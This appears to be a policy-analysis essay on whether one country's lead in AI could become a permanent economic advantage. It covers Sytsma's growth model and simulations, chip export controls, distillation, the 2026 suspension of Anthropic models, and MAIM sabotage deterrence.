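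The Council's evidence is mixed. In 2024, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Chinese state was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. In May 2025, the United States had about 74% of the AI computing power in a sample that covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Yet the best models from Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the top 200, were only 11 months behind the best American ones. AI use is also spread far more widely than AI development. The United States accounts for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity.

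These figures suggest that a country can come close to the frontier in models while remaining far behind in hardware. The hardware gap may not matter much if AI stays cheap and widely available, but it would matter a great deal if rich countries used their hardware to replace labour. Cheap workers are the main thing many poor countries offer investors, and robots that did the same work could draw the investment away. In one study the Council cites, the largest gains go to the United States, and the gap between countries widens, when AI replaces mainly unskilled labour.

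The Council's paper can't show whether a second divergence is coming. It deliberately leaves out AGI, and it is a political document that presents the Trump administration's policies as the way to American dominance.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Anton Leicht starts from the case the Council leaves out, in which AI transforms the economy and American companies take most of the gains. Some 193 countries have no frontier developer of their own to tax or regulate. AI would still disrupt them, because foreign companies would undercut their exporters and criminals would attack their computer systems. But their governments would have no AI revenue to compensate the people who lost out.

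In 2026, companies and governments outside the United States first experienced restricted access. Anthropic's first list of partners for Claude Mythos included none of them, which gave a few American firms a two-month head start. According to Leicht, Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to add more partners. Later, the administration used export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, which in effect cut off the whole world from another model, Claude Fable 5.

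A two-month gap may not matter much to a company that needs two years to bring a product to market. Leicht thinks it matters more where AI systems compete directly, as in cyber attacks or financial trading, because the better system wins however capable the other is. He also thinks followers will find it harder to stay close as the cost of computing rises and Chinese companies release fewer open models.

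Countries on what Leicht calls the periphery would fall behind the leading economies, though they would not become poor by today's standards. For example, if a country grew by 3% a year for 20 years while the leading economies grew by 15%, it would be 1.8 times as rich as before, and they would be 16 times as rich. The ratio of its output to theirs would fall to about a ninth of what it was. Its people might live well, but its exports would buy a much smaller share of world output, and its government would find it hard to resist a leading power that wanted its land or its support.

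### What the others can bargain with

The factories that make diffusion hard to stop also give their owners bargaining power. Advanced AI can design a medicine, but someone has to test and manufacture it. Leicht points to the industrial skills of Germany, Italy and Japan and to India's drug production. Suppliers to the AI industry have bargaining power too, because nobody can build frontier systems without ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips.

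Countries that lack such industries could host American data centres if they have land, electricity or voters who tolerate them, and ask in return for access to the models that run there. An American government that broke the deal would risk losing computing power its companies had already paid for. Leicht advises making these deals directly with the AI companies, which would then have a reason to lobby Washington on their partners' behalf. Hosting military bases also gives countries leverage.

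He warns against trying to become self-sufficient instead. A government that makes its businesses use weaker domestic AI makes their products worse or more expensive, and it may then have to protect those businesses from foreign competition too. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and then returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch. A protected Europe would be growing more slowly than the United States, so each year of protection would make it harder to reopen to foreign competition.

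A joint project might avoid that. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, using some three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about $25 trillion a year, so the project would cost them roughly half a percent of their output each year. Leicht doesn't expect it to happen. Finance ministries don't like to borrow for a project with no clear way to earn the money back, and the United States could withhold the chips and the AI coding tools that the engineers would want.

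None of these bargaining positions is permanent. The leader can build its own factories, and superintelligent systems might find a way to do without ASML's machines or Taiwan's chips. Foreign investors may also buy important manufacturers before governments realise what they are worth, so Leicht wants governments to screen such purchases closely. The poorest countries have the least to trade, since few own anything the AI industry can't get elsewhere.

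Suppliers' bargaining power depends on how many frontier developers there are. If two developers need the same German factory or Dutch machine, its owner can make them compete for it, or wait a few months for the second to catch up. If there is only one developer, and it can wait longer than its suppliers, they will have to accept what it offers.

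## When does a temporary lead become permanent?

A supplier that turns down the leader's first offer is betting that a second developer will soon catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) formally models when that bet would fail. In his model, the size of a lead has little to do with whether it lasts. A lead keeps growing if being ahead helps the leader more than copying helps the follower, and fades if copying helps more.

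Sytsma calls the first situation a decisive economic advantage. The leader's advantage keeps widening, and without a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because the leader is only much richer, and Sytsma leaves open whether it could turn that wealth into military or political power. Davidson's leader outgrows the others once its economy is the largest, whereas Sytsma's two economies start out equal except that one has a short head start.

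### Four gaps and three equations

The leader and the follower can each be a country or a bloc of countries. The model follows how far apart they are in four respects:

- **Technology (Δx)** is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
- **Deployment (Δz)** is how much extra labour AI supplies across the economy.
- **Hardware (Δh)** is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.
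- **Capital (Δκ)** is all the other machines and buildings, per worker.

Every gap is a natural logarithm. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

and three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

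change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which comes from temporary outside advantages such as better laboratories or looser regulation.

Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth (λx is a single symbol). When λx is negative, the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve in five years if nothing else affected it. λx is positive when better AI speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower.

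The other terms connect the gaps. β is what the leader learns from using AI widely. The leader can learn only from systems it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how much of any extra income goes into more hardware. τ slows deployment only when deployment runs ahead of the hardware.

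In the fast version of the model, investment follows productivity immediately, and the income gap equals the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, Δx + Δz. In the slow version, capital builds up over many years. If the two gaps add up to 1, the leader in the slow version is at first about twice as rich as the follower, and gradually becomes 2.7 times as rich if the gaps stay the same. When hardware is plentiful, slow capital delays the effect of a lead on incomes but can't stop the lead from growing.

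### How a lead feeds itself

A positive λx is enough to make the lead grow. If λx is 0.25, the logarithm of the technology gap doubles about every 2.8 years, and the ratio between leader and follower squares each time. This accelerating growth is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. A 10% lead becomes 21%, then 46%, and after 14 years the leader is about 21 times ahead. Less than three years later, it is more than 400 times ahead.

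A lead can also widen when λx is negative. Using AI generates experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. When hardware is plentiful, the loop overcomes copying if

βρ > λxλz

Two of his illustrative cases fall on opposite sides of this threshold.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
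| λx and λz | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.2 and −0.2 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| While hardware is plentiful | The gap closes | The gap widens |

In the scaling-wall case, the gap eventually halves about every four years. In the flywheel case, a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment is almost five times ahead in each after four years. Copying is nearly as fast in the flywheel case, so the difference comes almost entirely from β and ρ.

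The flywheel can't turn at that speed for long, because deployment soon outruns the hardware. The leader can then learn only from the AI it has the machines to run. But it is also richer, so it can buy more machines. With fast capital, this reinvestment loop keeps the gap widening if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02. The hardware shortage slows the leader, but the lead still grows, and its logarithm doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year.

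Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites DeepSeek, whose cheap January 2025 model seemed to match American ones but did not narrow the hardware gap.

The thresholds don't show how fast a gap changes. Sytsma's "stable gap" case counts as converging once hardware is scarce. But with his numbers, the gap would eventually take about 32 years to halve, so the lead would look permanent to a government or an investor.

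### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time.

| Term | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date, and estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research |
| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
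| λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of national output |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | No direct evidence |
| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No direct evidence |
| φ, ξ and ψ | 0 to 1 | No direct evidence |

The head start, meaning the time the outside advantages last rather than the time a follower needs to catch up, was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Three months with φ at 0.5 would put the leader only 13% ahead in technology, while two years with φ at 1 would put it about seven times ahead, before any feedback.

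About 21% of the runs converged. Another 28% diverged but fell short of a hundredfold gap in income, and in those runs the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The remaining 51% reached a hundredfold gap. To reach that gap in 20 years from equal incomes, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's has to grow about 26% a year. If the two had equal populations and the leader then spent a tenth of its annual income on AI hardware, that would equal ten years of the follower's total output.

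| Head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years. But it hardly changes the share of runs that converge, because the conditions that decide whether a gap closes don't depend on the head start.

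Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. The reinvestment loop drove 80 of the others, and the pure flywheel drove two. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median explosion run took about 10 years to reach that gap, and the fastest took about three. The median run without an explosion took about 14.5 years.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

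Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the draws. In those runs, the leader's technology reinforced itself even before any other factor was counted. They all count as diverging, because λz is always negative, so λxλz is negative and therefore less than βρ, which can't be negative. With these ranges, at most about 38% of the runs could have converged, whatever the other terms were.

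About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs that should have had a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave a positive λx a one in ten chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of 51%.

Even the 5% depends on guesses about β and ρ. With both drawn evenly from 0 to 1, βρ averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λxλz averages only 0.034, and the flywheel condition holds in about 86% of draws. The threshold is therefore easy to pass with these ranges, and when the flywheel fails, the cause is nearly always a lack of hardware. Sytsma, however, partly attributes the shortage of pure flywheels to how few draws meet the conditions.

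The top of the λx range also has a problem. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, or roughly 1.4 a year on a log scale. He assumes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives about 0.5.

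In the model, λx multiplies the gap, so a larger gap grows faster. With λx at 0.5, a gap of 4 grows four times as fast as a gap of 1. Suppose the gap starts at 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. If the gap grew by a fixed 0.5 a year, whatever its size, it would reach 6 after ten years, a lead of about 400 times. With λx at 0.5, it would reach about 148, and the leader's technology would be better by a factor with more than 60 digits, which no economy could achieve.

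Sytsma says his results describe how the model behaves and don't forecast real events. But in his summary he cites the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". That goes too far, because the most important assumption is a positive λx, and he built it into most of the runs.

### Is AI research feeding itself this strongly?

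*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating even if companies add no staff or computing power. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Making algorithms 15% more efficient raises a model's score by about one point and takes roughly 15% more research effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

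Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and gave coders little or no help. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, compounded. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

The true figure could be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. It could also be rising, because the newest models seem to help research more per point than older ones did. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

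This calculation concerns AI progress as a whole, while λx concerns the gap between two competitors. Crossing the 15% threshold would help the leader pull away, but λx would become positive only if that effect outweighed everything the follower learned by copying. So current evidence gives little reason to think λx is positive, and a simulation that sets λx above zero in 62% of its runs is probably too favourable to the leader.

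Cunningham and colleagues also include an economic loop like Sytsma's, in which better AI earns money that buys more computing power. They think this is obviously happening already inside AI companies. But investors, rather than customers, pay for most of those companies' spending, so a firm with little revenue can still buy chips if investors expect it to catch up. The loop is therefore a weaker barrier to catching up for firms than for countries. A government can borrow too, but a country far behind can't easily raise several times its annual output.

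### What if a bigger gap is easier to close?

In Sytsma's equations, a follower with a negative λx closes the same share of the technology gap each year, whether the gap is small or large. A wide gap might be easier to close, because the follower has more to copy and a stronger reason to try. Sytsma accepts this in a footnote, writing that if catching up became faster as the gap grew, the lead would level off at some very large but finite size instead of growing for ever.

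The effect need not be very large. Suppose λx is 0.2 when the two are level and falls by 0.1 for each unit of the gap. If nothing else drives it, the technology gap stops growing at 2, a lead of about seven times. If λx falls by only 0.04 per unit, the gap stops growing at 5, a lead of about 150 times. Nobody has measured this effect, and its size could determine whether the leader is a rich country that others can live with or one they can't resist.

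A rival model has a stopping point built in. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. If both sides do research at a steady pace, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ share closed each month

For example, suppose the leader gains 3 points of capability a month, the follower gains 1 through its own research, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. A gap of 5 points grows toward 20 and a gap of 40 shrinks toward 20, because at 20 the follower gains another 2 points a month from diffusion and matches the leader's pace. The leader stays ahead for as long as both continue at these rates, but its permanent lead of about 20 points does not give it a decisive economic advantage.

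If research on both sides became ten times faster and diffusion still closed a tenth of the gap each month, the gap would settle at 200 points. The leader would cover those 200 points in just under seven months, the same time it took to cover the original 20. Kokotajlo's two cars behave the same way.

Gan's figures are illustrative and come from a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind. In that scenario, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress. Gan infers the four-fifths share from the scenario rather than measuring it. If the true share is much smaller, the gap settles at a larger size.

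Sytsma's later paper, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), argues that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. This also helps followers, since it makes any particular capability hard to keep exclusive for long. As with distillation, though, the leader may have a better capability by then.

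### The people and countries the model leaves out

Like Davidson's argument, all 4,000 runs assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma also works out a version in which it is an imperfect substitute. In that version, 1% more AI adds only about 0.5% to an economy's effective labour if AI already supplies half of it, and 0.9% if AI supplies nine-tenths.

A lead in deployment therefore matters less while people still do much of the work, and more as AI takes over that work. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change when a decisive economic advantage emerges, but not necessarily prevent it. That seems right for the deployment gap, but he didn't simulate imperfect substitution, so we don't know how many of the hundredfold gaps would still appear within 20 years.

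The model's blocs also have no allies and don't trade goods or services with each other. A real follower might buy AI services from the leader, or pool its hardware with a third country's. The model fixes the share of income each bloc saves, though a country that feared falling behind for good would probably invest more. It also treats hardware as a single quantity, so the follower can't hold back the one machine or material that the leader needs.

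Other omissions favour the follower, because the leader in the model never sabotages its rival or uses its wealth to buy up the rival's suppliers. The model also assumes that AI does what its owners want, which makes rapid deployment look safer for both sides than it may be.

The model is only a loose guide for a private firm, because its "income" is a whole economy's output per person. A firm could still benefit from the same feedback loops, but its investors might leave or its government might step in, and the equations include neither possibility. The model best fits a state-directed project, provided the state also gets AI into use across its economy. It also fits an alliance if the members invest as one.

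### Could the follower break the loop?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and went back to the moment the leader first became five times as rich as the follower. He then gave the follower one of two policies for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, makes it harder to turn income into hardware, and reduces what the leader learns from deployment. "Ecosystem containment" mainly limits how widely the leader can sell and use its AI in other countries.

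| Policy | Hundredfold gaps avoided, explosion runs | Hundredfold gaps avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the explosion runs and 6.9 years in the others. Denial works well against the reinvestment loop because it weakens several of its steps at once. However, the 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

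Strong denial does poorly against explosions largely because its effect is small. It lowers λx by 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. If λx starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.19, and the logarithm of the gap doubles every 3.6 years instead of every 2.8. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do far better, if anyone could carry it out. So the test shows only that modest measures fail against a strong explosion.

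The policies also cost the follower nothing, and the leader doesn't retaliate. In reality, a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person would struggle to control the leader's supply chains unless it owned something the leader couldn't replace.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best in runs with an explosion, where strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts early enough, and much less often if it waits. In runs without an explosion, force matters at least as much as timing. Strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it works three times as well as weak denial.

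A follower that acts early also has to act before it can tell what kind of race it is in. Sytsma's illustrative cases all begin with the same six-month head start, and during that period the scaling wall and the intelligence explosion follow almost the same path.

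## What could states do to keep or break a lead?

A state that leads in AI can deny its rivals hardware, restrict their use of its models and guard its secrets. Its rivals can copy what it sells, build their own chips, or damage its project before it finishes. Either side can offer to slow down if the other does. The United States has tried all three of the leader's methods on China, and in autumn 2026 the two governments also began to talk about limits.

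### Controls on chips

The United States at first restricted sales only to particular Chinese firms. In October 2022 it imposed much broader controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Belfield, who called the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best chips.

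In January 2026 the US government loosened its export controls on AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review licence applications to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. An American laboratory must test the chips first, and the seller can send China at most half as many as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

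The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 at the earliest. The cap would let Nvidia sell that many to China only if it shipped six million to American customers. Chinese companies have ordered few so far, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

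The government tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent one abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. The very large project that Harris and Harris describe would need two million H100s. A developer couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the work across linked data centres, because the rule counts them as one.

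The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau that issued it used to tell companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), but the government acted before it became law.

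### Have the controls lengthened the lead?

China is far behind the US in AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. That drop would happen even if Huawei's output stayed flat, provided Nvidia's quadrupled. The Hudson Institute, in an analysis that favours export controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

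The gap in models is much smaller. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has not grown steadily as the controls tightened. This whole period comes after the broad controls of October 2022, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. Without the controls, China might have been two months behind, or it might have been six.

One reason for the difference is that Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone. They have also bought Nvidia chips legally, rented them abroad and smuggled them. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 chips, which is enough to matter to a single developer but only a twentieth of what Harris and Harris's project would need.

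*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that US export controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, while Chinese developers learned to do more with less computing power. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is critical of the controls, says the debate has shifted from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it. Even AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), which credits them with giving the US a commanding lead in important respects, says the effect may not last.

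The controls have probably lengthened the American lead, but nobody has shown by how many months. They should matter more as projects grow and AI takes over more of the research, because a follower who learns the leader's method would still lack the chips to use it. The gap was wider in late 2026, which fits this, although American companies were also making their models harder to copy at the time.

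Export controls can preserve a country's or an alliance's lead, but not one American firm's lead over another, because firms such as OpenAI and Google can buy the same chips.

### Limits on who may use a model

Selling access to a model lets rivals learn from it. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using millions of requests to distil American models. The developers allegedly hid behind intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development, though the advisory's summary gives no figure.

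China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Other evidence supports a milder version of the American claim. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become routine in industry. In one academic project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Distillation can't reproduce everything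 a leading model does, and it still takes a lot of computing power.

A government can also stop foreigners from using a model at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how American export law moved from chips to weights and then to models. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it. But the laws behind the Diffusion Rule still allow the government to restrict a particular company's models, as it did in June 2026.

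On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order four days later, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

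Anthropic had to make promises in return for the US lifting its export ban on Mythos and Fable. According to the commerce secretary's letter, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

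The government took a leading firm's best models off the market in one evening with an official letter. This is the clearest evidence so far that a private firm couldn't keep superintelligence from its own government. But the order was a clumsy way to keep a national lead, because it cut off American customers as well as Chinese ones and barred some of the researchers the lead depends on.

Theft would bypass all these limits, so Harris and Harris want isolated networks and vetted staff. But the better a leader hides its work, the less its rivals know about how close it is to superintelligence, and that uncertainty might make them more likely to attack.

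### The threat of sabotage

A follower can try to slow the leader by peaceful means, but in Sytsma's simulations even the strongest of these rarely stopped an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to turn to sabotage.

If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, that state might be able to find all of a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down whatever missiles survived a first strike. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it. If the state loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger. In both cases the rival has a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

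A state could respond to a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence with covert operations that spoil a training run, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. A state that expects this response gains little by trying for sole control, so it and its rivals hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that states should make it more stable.

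MAIM is an imperfect parallel to nuclear deterrence because it requires a state to attack first, based on its beliefs about an unfinished computer program, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. For MAIM's threat to keep the peace, rivals must be able to see a project's progress, recognize when it has gone too far, and stop it without starting a war.

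#### Could rivals see it coming?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of what the other is doing, and to sabotage it. Rivals can easily see a large data centre, but not what it is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose addressing this with espionage and some inspection of data centres.

Rivals also have to notice the danger and act in time. Suppose they need two months to notice that a project has begun to accelerate, a month to decide what to do and another month to prepare an attack. They could stop a two-year takeoff but not a three-month one. Deterrence is therefore weakest in a fast takeoff, when a single winner is most likely.

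#### Would they know when to act?

AI improves gradually, so a state deciding when to attack a rival's project has no single event, like a missile launch, to respond to. Waiting until superintelligence was beyond doubt would be too late, but a state that attacked at the first sign of automated research would already have attacked in 2026, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reported it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell one another in advance what they would do at each stage. They also count defining the thresholds for these stages among the field's "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. Researchers don't agree on how to measure AGI, so two hostile governments would probably have to settle on a cruder measure, such as the computing power in one project. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would miss an advance in software.

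#### Could they stop it without a war?

Disabling a data centre may be cheap, if the $30,000 attack that Harris and Harris describe is typical. But if an attacker seven months behind put the leader's site out of action for six months, it would still be a month behind, even if the leader did no work in the meantime. A leader with other sites could carry on, and destroying one building accomplishes little once copies of the weights exist in several places. The attacker would have to keep attacking, and the leader would have time to retaliate.

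*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* offers three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These show that states will sabotage a dangerous weapons programme. But Iran and Germany had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Germany was already at war with the attackers. North Korea had tested a bomb before the reported cyber operations began, and the operations didn't stop it from building more.

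Hendrycks and colleagues mention two closer cases. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. This suggests that a state might rather live with a powerful rival than risk a war to prevent one.

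*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could improve surveillance and cyber defence enough to make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only missile strikes, and a peace that rested on the threat to bomb another power's data centres would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put data centres far from cities so that even a physical attack would kill few people, but this might also make an attack more tempting.

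MAIM seems most plausible as a restraint on a slow, visible state project. It applies less clearly to a private firm that reaches superintelligence inside data centres its customers also use. A foreign government would have to decide whether to attack another country's company, and the company couldn't negotiate on the country's behalf. An alliance would be harder to disable because it could spread its data centres over several countries, each with its own reasons to retaliate.

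### The Manhattan Trap

People who want their country to race to build superintelligence usually believe it would bring decisive power. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this belief undermines the case for racing, because if it is true and rivals know it, they have a strong reason to attack the leader before it wins.

A rival has more reason to attack the leader if it thinks the leader is likely to achieve dominance. Suppose the rival values its independence at 100 and thinks an attack would work half the time. It also sees a one in five chance that the attack would start a war with losses of 50, so the expected loss from attacking is 10. If it thinks the leader has a 10% chance of achieving dominance, an attack prevents an expected loss of only 5, so it does not attack. If it thinks the chance is 50%, an attack prevents an expected loss of 25, so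 it attacks. Speeches claiming that the winner will take everything raise the rival's estimate of that chance.

Donald Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. His administration uses "SI" to mean all AI, so it's hard to know how literally a foreign government should take the remark.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the state choosing between the rows.

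| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose holding back is worth 4 to a state if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 and 2 in those cases. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 4p from holding back and 2 + p from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds, so good evidence about the rival's behaviour can change the decision. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does.

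The argument depends on whether a lone winner would be worse off than a state that had agreed to share. Katzke and Futerman say it would, because the race brings a risk of war and of losing control of the AI. A leader who thought its defences were strong and its AI obedient would value winning more. The argument is a good reason for caution, but it won't stop a government that is confident about both.

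### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*. He expects an intelligence explosion to be dangerous, and thinks developers may need to pause during it to check that their systems can be trusted. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on those checks and still be well ahead, while one with a two-month lead would have to continue without stopping to check.

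This is a strong argument against a close race. Dario Amodei's view rests on the same reasoning. He thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, which makes chip controls and a slower pace parts of one plan. With a seven-month lead, for example, American developers could stop for three months and still be four months ahead.

A pause for safety work would require all of a country's developers to stop together. Google caught up with GPT-5 in a little over three months, so OpenAI would lose its whole lead if it paused for that long while Google carried on. A state that directed all its developers could use the country's lead over its rivals for this work, while a firm acting alone has only its own much shorter lead.

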